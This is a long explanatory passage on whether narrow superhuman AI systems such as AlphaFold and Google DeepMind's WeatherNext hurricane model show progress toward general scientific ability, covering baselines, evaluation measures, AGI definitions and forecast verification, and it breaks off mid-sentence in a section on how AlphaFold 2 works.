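# Superhuman AI at narrow physical modelling tasks, and what it shows about general scientific ability

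## What the claim says and which comparisons it depends on

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids, more accurately than any scientist can. It can do no other scientific work, such as choosing a protein worth studying, planning an experiment to check its own prediction, or telling a student why the chain folded that way. Forecasting rain would require building and training a different system.

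A physical modelling task is one that involves predicting a state or property of a physical system from a description of it. Examples include predicting a protein's shape, forecasting a hurricane's path, and computing how electrons arrange themselves in a crystal. AlphaFold is a narrow system because its developers trained it for a small family of tasks, and it cannot perform others without new training. A general-purpose model, usually built on a language model (a neural network trained to continue text), can attempt most tasks given in words, code or images.

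Besides making predictions, scientists choose questions, form hypotheses, design experiments, and interpret and explain the results. General scientific ability means being able to do all of this, across fields. Biologists who use AlphaFold still do the rest themselves. For example, they might suspect that a protein matters in a disease, submit its sequence, notice a pocket in the predicted shape where a drug might bind, and work out how to test the idea in a laboratory.

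### Possible, common, uninformative

People cite systems like AlphaFold to support three claims that need different evidence. The most modest, which one good case is enough to prove, is that a machine can beat every expert at a physical modelling task and still lack general scientific ability.

A bolder claim is that such systems are common. The published literature is poor evidence for this, because a reader who judged by journals alone would greatly overestimate how many superhuman specialists exist. *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* describes how McGreivy, during his doctorate at Princeton, tried a popular kind of neural network on equations from plasma physics. The network had done well on the examples in the paper that introduced it. It failed on a different, very simple equation until McGreivy had tuned it at length, and no amount of tuning helped on a slightly harder one. He presented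 these failures only on a poster at an obscure conference, and it was four years before anyone published a paper on how such networks fail. McGreivy also cites a list, compiled by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of 648 papers in 30 fields that contain data leakage, an error in which information from the test cases gets into the training data and inflates the score. He does accept that the advances in protein folding and weather forecasting are real.

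Most of the argument is over the claim that a narrow system's success is little evidence of how near general scientific AI is. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) calls the opposite view the "first-step fallacy", a term she borrows from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The fallacy is to assume that every improvement in a program moves the field along a continuum that ends in general AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

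Two of Mitchell's examples, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its question-answering system Watson, did not grow into anything general. But another is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that admirers called a step toward general intelligence. Today's general-purpose models descend from it and similar systems. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reports that AI researchers are nowhere near a consensus on whether narrow AI and general AI lie on a continuum. Most of the older community that works on general AI expects a qualitative difference between the two. Many who came to the subject after the recent successes of neural networks expect a series of small improvements to lead from narrow AI to general AI.

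A success is a step towards general AI if its method carries over to many other tasks, so calling something a first-step fallacy doesn't show whether it is such a step. Language models learn from text about nearly everything, and their method did carry over. There is much less reason to expect that of a network that takes in amino acid sequences.

AlphaFold does not have general scientific ability. Whether AI as a whole is close to having it is a separate question, and the evidence on that comes mostly from testing general-purpose models. Someone who thinks those models are already close can agree with everything above about AlphaFold.

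### Two ways to compute a prediction

Before machine learning, computers usually did physical modelling tasks by running a physics-based model, a program that computes a prediction by solving equations of physics, usually approximately. To predict how heat spreads along a metal bar, for example, the program divides the bar into points and stores a temperature for each. At every time step, it moves each temperature a fixed fraction of the way towards the average of its two neighbours, which approximates the heat equation. It repeats this until it reaches the time of interest. Larger problems work in a similar way but need far more computation. Halving the spacing between points in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and usually requires shorter time steps too.

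The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in a material. As titotal's *AI is not taking over material science (for now)* explains, its number of terms grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so no conventional computer could solve it exactly even for one salt crystal. Materials scientists mostly rely on an approximation, density functional theory, that keeps the number of terms manageable. Nobody knows the exact form of one of its ingredients, the exchange-correlation functional, and the University of Michigan's *Quantum chemistry* (2025) describes an attempt to uncover it. Physics-based calculations therefore still contain errors, so a competing method could be more accurate.

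A learned emulator is a neural network trained on observations or simulations to give the prediction directly, without the step-by-step solution. DeWitt, a climate scientist, describes the usual method in *The new AI for science is different*. Developers collect many pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a system's starting conditions and its final state, and train a network to get from one to the other. The network is in effect a long formula f with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights w. In training, a computer runs the formula on an input x, compares the result f(x; w) with the known output y, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights. A prediction then takes one or a few passes through the formula, which is usually much faster than stepping through time on a grid.

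How accurate an emulator can become depends largely on where its training pairs come from. An emulator trained only on the output of a physics-based model also learns that model's mistakes, so at best it is a faster copy. If it learns from measurements, as AlphaFold did from protein structures determined in the laboratory, it can become more accurate than any existing physics-based model.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in the data from which a system learned. If the data contain ten thousand mild storms and three violent ones, the weights will mostly reflect mild storms, and a good average score can hide large errors on violent ones. Mitchell describes neural networks that make unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data, and attributes these errors to shortcut learning, in which a network learns a statistical association that gives correct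 answers for the wrong reasons. Physics-based models can also fail on unfamiliar cases, because their approximations may not hold there, but their underlying equations are the same for violent and mild storms.

### Narrow and general on the "Levels of AGI" grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the most convenient definitions of "narrow" and "general". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's grid, drawn up largely at Google DeepMind, separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

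| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks inside a computer system |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
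| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None in 2023 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold; the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; none in 2023 |

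From Level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a system only with people fluent in English. A general rating is the minimum level a system reaches on most cognitive tasks, and the system may do better on some of them. Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at the superhuman end of the narrow column because they judge that it does a single task better than the world's top scientists. Greater accuracy at that task would not move it into the general column.

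The grid comes with a separate scale for autonomy, on which the treatment of AlphaFold is less convincing. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of "AI as an Expert", a level at which the AI drives the interaction while people guide it or do subtasks. But with AlphaFold the biologist drives the interaction, deciding which sequence to submit and how to interpret the result.

The grid is useless as a ranking of current systems because its examples date from 2023, were approximate even then, and general-purpose models have changed enormously since. Its definitions also have gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, approves of the explicit axis for generality but finds the mapping from percentiles to levels unfinished. Google DeepMind has since moved towards profiles of ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward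 AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and plotting each result against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, likewise sets its standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Neither standard is equivalent to general scientific ability, since most well-educated adults could not run a research programme and a system might meet both standards without being able to run one.

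### Superhuman compared with whom?

The claim "better than every human" does not specify which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that the answer depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since the car would replace that driver. Burnell and colleagues ask that people in a comparison get the same tools as the AI system.

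A system's baseline is the person, team or method it is compared with. In physical modelling, an unaided person is a very weak baseline. Nobody can solve the equations for air flowing over a wing in their head, so almost any working program is superhuman by that standard, including programs from decades before neural networks. Calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic, and they are at Level 0 in the grid only because they aren't AI.

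An expert using the best older software is much harder to beat. So is an official expert forecast, such as the hurricane forecasts that government meteorologists issue after weighing several computer models. People want to know whether the new system improves on what they would otherwise have used, and these baselines come closer to testing that.

In fluid dynamics, results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Engineers and physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary over space and time. Many papers had reported that neural networks did this faster than standard numerical methods, some by a factor of up to a million. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) systematically reviewed this research in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Of the 76 papers that claimed to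 beat a standard method, 60 had used a weak baseline, meaning that they ignored more advanced numerical methods or did not compare on equal terms. All the papers with large speedups were in this group. McGreivy also ran networks against stronger solvers himself and found the networks no faster, or at most slightly faster.

The same network is far ahead of a person with a pencil, orders of magnitude faster than a slow solver, and about level with a good one. Some researchers are less pessimistic about the field than McGreivy. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a team at Google Research that had independently reached similar findings, moved on to weather and climate, where AI seemed more promising. Johannes Brandstetter, co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, expects better results on complex industrial problems. Their disagreement with McGreivy is about future applications and does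 not affect the count of weak baselines.

The term "superhuman" is useful only if the writer specifies the measure on which the system outperforms the best human experts and the tools those experts used. The measure matters because a system can be faster than the experts but less reliable.

### Savants and strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects what it calls the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman, as the grid might suggest. It finds this model in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected narrow AI to keep becoming less narrow, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its rejection of the model builds on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider.

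Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses "savant systems" for AI that combines extreme abilities with serious deficits relative to people. Her examples are chatbots, which can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make up facts. She regards them as general intelligences because they integrate material across topics and senses, but they don't meet her standard for "strict AGI", which is behaving like a normal human. She thinks they may never meet it, because no developer would remove a superhuman skill to fit a definition. People who wait for humanlike AI as the warning sign of superintelligence could miss what is already happening.

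Schneider puts chess and Go programs in a separate category, as systems that excel in a single domain. AlphaFold is more like those programs than like a chatbot, so it is not her central case of "savant AI", though it is often the first example people think of.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add an argument about measurement. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To rank all systems on a single scale, someone would have to list the types of task, weight each one, score every system and combine the scores. A different, equally reasonable set of weights could produce a very different order. With enough weight on predicting protein structures, AlphaFold would outrank a biology professor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", with patterns of strengths and weaknesses unfamiliar in people, and conclude that passing or failing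 a single test does not justify a judgment about a system's overall capacities.

That conclusion supports the claim that AlphaFold's accuracy is little evidence of general ability. It also means that one silly mistake by a general-purpose model doesn't prove that the model lacks general ability. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), describes the same unevenness in the most advanced models. It calls them "jagged" because they are expert at many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

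But if one system beats another at nearly everything, nearly every weighting gives the same order. A biologist can do thousands of things that AlphaFold cannot, so no sensible weighting makes AlphaFold the broader of the two. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrow compared with humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

### Are humans general?

If people are specialists too, the contrast between a narrow machine and a general human may look like vanity. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They argue that humans are bad at chess, since even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever,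 is weak next to a chess program that isn't particularly hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. On their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these, and that people, with finite memory and attention, can solve only a small fraction of all possible problems.

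The dispute about the brain matters little for AlphaFold, because the claim only compares AlphaFold with human scientists. Even if humans are a specialised species, human scientists choose questions, design experiments and explain results in many fields, and can retrain themselves for new ones, while AlphaFold does none of these things.

Goldfeder and colleagues pose a more serious challenge by recommending that developers build the strongest specialists and combine them where needed. They doubt that one system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task. If general scientific AI took the form of a collection of specialists, each new AlphaFold would be part of it, and its success would be evidence of progress after all. But something would still have to choose which specialist to use, give it a sensible problem and judge the result, and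 no protein predictor does these parts of research. Progress on them would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from general-purpose models.

The chess example also gives more reason to discount the word "superhuman" than the word "narrow". Human evolution never rewarded the ability to predict how a chain of amino acids folds, so people may be as bad at it, by any absolute standard, as they are at chess. If so, a machine can outperform every expert without coming close to the best possible prediction, and beating them doesn't by itself show how capable the machine is.

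## Checking that a system really beats people: hurricane forecasts

A hurricane is a tropical cyclone, a rotating storm that forms over warm ocean water, with winds of at least 64 knots (74 miles per hour). While a tropical cyclone is active in the Atlantic or the eastern North Pacific, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After each season the NHC scores these forecasts against what happened. Few experts leave such a complete record of their predictions, so hurricane forecasting is a good way to test whether a machine beats people.

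WeatherNext Cyclones is a narrow system from Google DeepMind whose forecasts the NHC first used in 2025. Checking whether it is superhuman takes five steps: name the baseline, name the measure, test the system on cases it has not seen, state the margin, and look at measures on which it does not beat the baseline.

### How WeatherNext makes a forecast

The model starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one from the present and one from six hours earlier. Each snapshot has 84 numbers for each of about a million grid points. These cover six quantities, such as temperature and wind, at each of 13 levels of the atmosphere, and six more at the surface. The model uses both snapshots to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the newest snapshot and repeats the step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

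At each step the network also produces cyclone maps, which the developers explain to their referees in *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026). One map gives the probability that a cyclone's centre lies near each point. The others give the strength and size that a storm would have if its centre were there. A tracking program links the high-probability points from one step to the next into a path and reads off the storm's wind speed along it. The next step takes only the atmosphere as input, not the cyclone maps.

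According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the network learned from nearly 20 terabytes of data on the global atmosphere and from IBTrACS, an international archive of the paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 storms. That is few storms for a network with about 180 million weights. The developers trained it on both datasets together so that what it learned about weather in general would help it predict cyclones. The cyclone data also helped it predict the atmosphere. A network trained on both placed storms more accurately than one trained on weather alone, even when a conventional program located the storms in the predicted atmosphere and ignored the cyclone maps.

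Weather is chaotic, so forecasters want an ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts for the same event whose spread shows how uncertain the outcome is. Weather centres usually make one by running a physics-based model from slightly different starting conditions. WeatherNext uses the same starting conditions for every member of the ensemble and varies the network instead, a method that Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. The developers trained four copies of the network separately, and each member comes from running one copy with 32 random numbers that slightly adjust its internal calculations. The same 32 numbers affect the whole map, so the forecast changes coherently rather than point by point.

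Training has to reward honest spread as well as accuracy. For each quantity at each point, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the computer compares them with the true value y:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better. The first term is the average error, and the second subtracts a credit for disagreement between the two forecasts. If the wind turns out to be 50 knots, forecasts of 40 and 40 score 10, while forecasts of 40 and 60 score 0. Exaggerating the uncertainty worsens the score over many cases, because the extra error is larger than the extra credit.

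A 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, which makes large ensembles practical. WeatherNext produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly strengthening, an ensemble of 50 probably won't include a forecast where that happens, while an ensemble of 1,000 will include about ten.

### What it still takes from physics

Michigan Public (2025) described AI models like this one as learning from history without any knowledge of physics. The network contains no equations of motion, but physics-based systems produced most of the history it learned from. Its main training archive is a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physics-based model to old observations.

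The starting snapshots come from ECMWF too. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations observe the atmosphere unevenly and do not measure all 84 quantities at a million points. ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation, adjusting a short forecast from its physics-based model to fit the latest observations. WeatherNext cannot run without the resulting estimate. A referee in *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* objected to wording that suggested the system was more self-sufficient, and the developers agreed that it depends on ECMWF's estimate.

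WeatherNext can still be more accurate than the physics-based models, because it learned from atmospheric data corrected by observations and from storm records compiled by human analysts. The storm records matter most for intensity, since ECMWF's gridded data systematically underestimate cyclones' strength.

Nobody fully understands why the intensity forecasts are so good. A storm's strength depends on processes in its small inner core, which the leading US hurricane model simulates on a grid with points two kilometres apart, while WeatherNext's points are about 28 kilometres apart. A smaller version with points 111 kilometres apart also performs well, and Google DeepMind calls the explanation an open research question. The network presumably estimates a storm's strength from the conditions around it.

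### The baseline: rival models or human forecasters

The developers published their results in *Nature* in August 2026. Their main baselines were other models. They used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for tracks, and HAFS, the US hurricane model with the two-kilometre grid, for intensity and size. They also compared WeatherNext with GenCast, an earlier AI weather model from Google DeepMind, after correcting GenCast's tendency to underestimate wind speeds. A referee called it unfair to compare the average of 50 WeatherNext forecasts with a single HAFS run, since averaging cancels some of the random error. The developers answered that the average is the natural best guess from an ensemble, and added a comparison using individual members.

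These are strong baselines, but none of them is human. The human baseline is the NHC's official forecast, written by forecasters who consult physics-based models, statistical models, and consensus forecasts that combine several models. The 2025 season was also the first in which the NHC used AI models in real time (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). Google DeepMind credits WeatherNext with helping the NHC forecast that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

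The experts who make the official forecast could look at WeatherNext's output, so the forecast is not purely human. That makes it harder to beat than a forecast by unaided experts, and any margin probably understates WeatherNext's lead over forecasters who had never seen its output.

Timing could also make the comparison unfair. The NHC publishes its forecast three hours after the nominal starting time, before many models have finished running. When a model is late, the NHC takes its previous run and shifts it to match the storm's latest observed position. The NHC scores this shifted version, so WeatherNext doesn't benefit from information that arrived after the human forecasters' deadline.

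### The measure: distance, wind speed and skill

Track error is the distance between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its position in the "best track", the storm history that NHC analysts write afterwards. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and actual maximum wind speed. The analysts use their judgment to smooth the best track, which can move a centre by five or ten miles, but this hardly matters when a forecast is off by 60 miles.

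Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a very simple method:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of the simple method, which for tracks uses only the storm's recent motion and the typical behaviour of past storms. At three days ahead in the Atlantic in 2025, the average error was 293.5 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres) for the simple method, 81.4 for the NHC and 66.5 for WeatherNext. That gives the NHC a skill of 72% and WeatherNext a skill of 77%. Cangialosi and colleagues, who compare models by skill, write that WeatherNext "slightly outperformed" the NHC, but WeatherNext's average error was 18% smaller than the NHC's. Both descriptions are accurate, but either one alone could mislead a reader about the size of the gap.

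The choice of forecasts to average also matters. The NHC compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so a model can't gain an advantage by skipping difficult storms. But a referee of the *Nature* paper pointed out that a similar rule there could favour a model that misses many storms but does well on the few it predicts. The paper's other tests partly answer this objection, because they also count false alarms and storms that had not yet formed when the forecast began.

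### Storms the model had not seen

Weather on one day resembles weather on the next. If developers split their data at random, Tuesday's storm could be in the training set and Wednesday's in the test set, which is a form of the data leakage that McGreivy warns about. The *Nature* paper avoids this by splitting the data by year. The developers trained the model on data through 2022 and tested it on 2023. They then added the 2023 data, retrained the model with the same procedure, and tested it on 2024.

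Each model has its own training period, so an evaluation of several models also has to check the test years against each one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones of hurricane strength and chooses test years for each model that fall outside its training period.

Live forecasts are an even safer test, because nobody can tune a model to a storm that hasn't happened yet. One of the referees had independently evaluated WeatherNext's live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for intensity than existing models, including for rapid strengthening. But most storms in a new season resemble earlier ones, so even a live test provides little evidence of how well a model forecasts record-breaking weather.

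### The margin in 2025 and 2026

The *Nature* paper's main result is that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates this gain of about a day with about a decade of progress at the rate of the past 20 years. WeatherNext's average position error at three days was around 100 kilometres.

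That one-day lead is over other models, not people. The NHC's figures for 2025 allow a direct comparison with human forecasters. The table gives average errors, with the NHC's first and WeatherNext's second.

| Time ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
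| 2 days | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 days | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 days | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

WeatherNext predicted storm tracks more accurately at most ranges, but its advantage differed between the oceans. In the Atlantic, its error was 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead, but it had no advantage by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate at one day, and WeatherNext was 27% better at four days and 22% better at five.

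The model's two-day Atlantic forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's forecasts for a day and a half ahead, a lead of roughly 12 hours. Its lead over human forecasters came close to a full day only at long range in the eastern Pacific, where its four-day forecasts were nearly as accurate as the NHC's three-day ones.

The five-day Atlantic averages come from 59 forecasts of no more than a dozen storms. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the 59 forecasts amount to fewer independent tests, and a difference of 3% in either direction is too small to be meaningful. Cangialosi and colleagues note that a few very bad cases pull the NHC's average error well above its median. A lead of 15% to 27% that appears in two oceans is harder to attribute to luck.

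The result held in the 2026 season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, WeatherNext beat the NHC's track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days but only kept pace on intensity. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the figures. When he updated his preliminary figures in mid-October, the model was still ahead on track. The NHC published its verification of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are probably some months away.

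The 30% could be a sign that the gap is growing, but some of the apparent improvement may only reflect where the storms were. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, concentrated the 2026 hurricanes there. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) counts ten in the eastern Pacific and one in the Atlantic. Franklin's figures cover both oceans, and in 2025 WeatherNext had a large lead for five-day forecasts in the Pacific and none in the Atlantic.

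The scorekeepers are not entirely independent of the model, since Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez all co-authored the *Nature* paper. But the scoring rules are public and simple, which leaves little room to favour WeatherNext, and Cangialosi works for the organisation whose forecasts the model beat.

### Hurricane Isaias

WeatherNext became famous for its forecasts of Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane on the five-category scale. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the United States had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west, nearer Louisiana or Mississippi. Their forecast landfall was a day or more too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. WeatherNext came closest to the actual landfall location and, three days in advance, predicted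 the time to within a few hours. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) takes these results from HurriLab, a weather company whose founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of the *Nature* paper.

An extra day's warning of where a hurricane will land is valuable to the people who live there, but Isaias is very weak evidence that WeatherNext beats human forecasters. HurriLab compared ensembles with one another, so its analysis doesn't show how WeatherNext did against the human forecast. Two equally good forecasters would each be closer on about half of all storms, and newspapers are more likely to write about a storm that a new model got right.

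A different famous storm would give a different impression. For Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, the NHC's forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency. WeatherNext's track forecasts for Melissa were comparable to the NHC's or slightly better. The evidence for the model is the two seasons' averages, which cover hundreds of forecasts, only a few of them for Isaias.

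### Where the model does not win

WeatherNext is better than the NHC's forecasters, with all their tools, at predicting where the centre of a storm will be at most ranges up to five days. "Superhuman at hurricane forecasting" is too broad a description of it, as intensity forecasts show most clearly. In the Atlantic in 2025, WeatherNext and the NHC were about level on intensity, and in the eastern Pacific the NHC had the smaller error at every range. In 2026, the best intensity forecasts up to early September came from a consensus forecast, which combines several models and corrects their known biases, rather than from WeatherNext or the NHC.

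ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, was much more uneven. In 2025 its track forecasts were about as good as WeatherNext's and better than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. Lowry writes that its intensity forecasts were worse than forecasts based only on the typical behaviour of past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports an average bias of almost −29 knots. With an error of that size, a Category 3 hurricane with winds of 100 knots would be forecast as a Category 1. When storms strengthened rapidly, by at least 30 knots within a day, the typical error was around 70 knots.

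This is partly because the grid is too coarse to represent the core of a storm in detail, and partly because the developers trained the AIFS to give a single forecast with the smallest average error. If a storm might be in either of two places, forecasting full-strength winds in one of them risks both predicting a storm where there is none and missing the real one. Forecasting weaker winds in both places gets a better average score. Training can therefore improve track forecasts while making intensity forecasts worse, as ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found. A version trained on forecasts several steps long had much better tracks but greatly underestimated intensity. A version without this training kept most of the improvement in track and had a much smaller intensity bias.

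In August 2026 Maier-Gerber and colleagues presented a correction for the AIFS's intensity forecasts. They left the AIFS unchanged and trained a second, much simpler system to predict its intensity errors from the storm's forecast track and strength and the surrounding atmosphere. They trained this system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. The bias shrank to about −2 knots and the average error fell by roughly two-thirds, to around 11 knots, level with WeatherNext and the NHC. For rapidly strengthening storms the error fell to about 23 knots, similar to that of the leading AI systems but slightly higher than the human forecasters' error.

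The AIFS episode shows how narrow such a system's skill can be. For the same storms, AIFS was among the best in the world at predicting where they would go, but worse than a table of averages at predicting how strong they would be. Such a gap would be very strange in a human forecaster. The weakness went away only when developers trained a system on intensity itself. WeatherNext does both tasks well because its developers trained it on both. A referee of the *Nature* paper listed predicting rainfall, which causes many of the deaths in tropical cyclones, among the tasks that still need work.

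Human forecasters are also steadier. A computer model can move a storm's predicted path west in one run and back east in the next, while NHC forecasters prefer to adjust gradually until they are confident a shift is real. They knowingly accept some loss of accuracy because officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. In the days before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, WeatherNext had much lower track errors than the NHC, but Lowry notes that its early forecasts jumped around far more. It is unclear how typical this was. In the NHC's comparison for 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts were more consistent than those of every model included, but the comparison did not include WeatherNext.

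## Finding out why a task gave way: protein structure prediction

WeatherNext improved on physics-based models that were already good, whereas AlphaFold succeeded at a task where physics-based models had made little progress in decades. AlphaFold is therefore a better case for studying what makes a scientific task solvable by a narrow system.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and a typical chain is a few hundred amino acids long. A cell builds the chain one amino acid at a time, and most chains then fold within seconds. Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it returned to its working shape without help. For many proteins, then, the amino acid sequence alone seems to determine the shape.

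Laboratories can read a protein's sequence from DNA for cents. Nielsen (2023) explains in *How is AI impacting science?* that finding the shape usually takes months per protein. One common method is to grow a crystal of the protein and work backwards from how it scatters X-rays, and any stage can fail. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) reports that only 35% of human proteins matched an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

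A computer can't feasibly find a protein's folded shape by trying every possible one. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer checking a trillion per second would need more than 10²⁸ years. A real chain doesn't try every shape, because the forces between its atoms steer it towards the folded one.

A physics-based model can simulate those forces, but only in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a millisecond of folding takes around a trillion steps. The forces are also hard to model accurately, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaFold 2, gives these reasons why simulation was difficult even for moderate-sized proteins. According to *Starting at Go*, by about 2010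 researchers had begun turning to statistical methods that use the record of evolution.

### The CASP contest

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, tests modelling groups on proteins they did not choose. Success is easy to claim when modellers choose their own examples, and researchers at Johns Hopkins University claimed in the 1990s to have largely solved the problem. For CASP, laboratories that are about to solve a structure give the organisers its sequence. Modelling groups send in predictions, typically within three weeks, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that the organisers pick difficult cases, so a structure drawn at random from the archive would usually be easier to predict.

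The main score is called GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can. It then finds the percentage of amino acids, P, whose central carbon atom is within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and takes the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82.

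CASP is a good test of whether a machine is superhuman. Nobody can look up the answers, and the baseline is more than a hundred groups of specialists, each using the best software it has.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases of known sequences for relatives of the protein, such as the same protein in other species. It lines up their sequences in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the amino acid chain. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein, and a positive charge on one attracts a negative charge on the other. A mutation that removes one charge tends to destabilise the protein unless a second mutation makes up for it. Columns 12 and 80 therefore tend to change together across thousands of species. So when two columns vary together, the amino acids at those positions probably touch, even if they are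 far apart along the chain.

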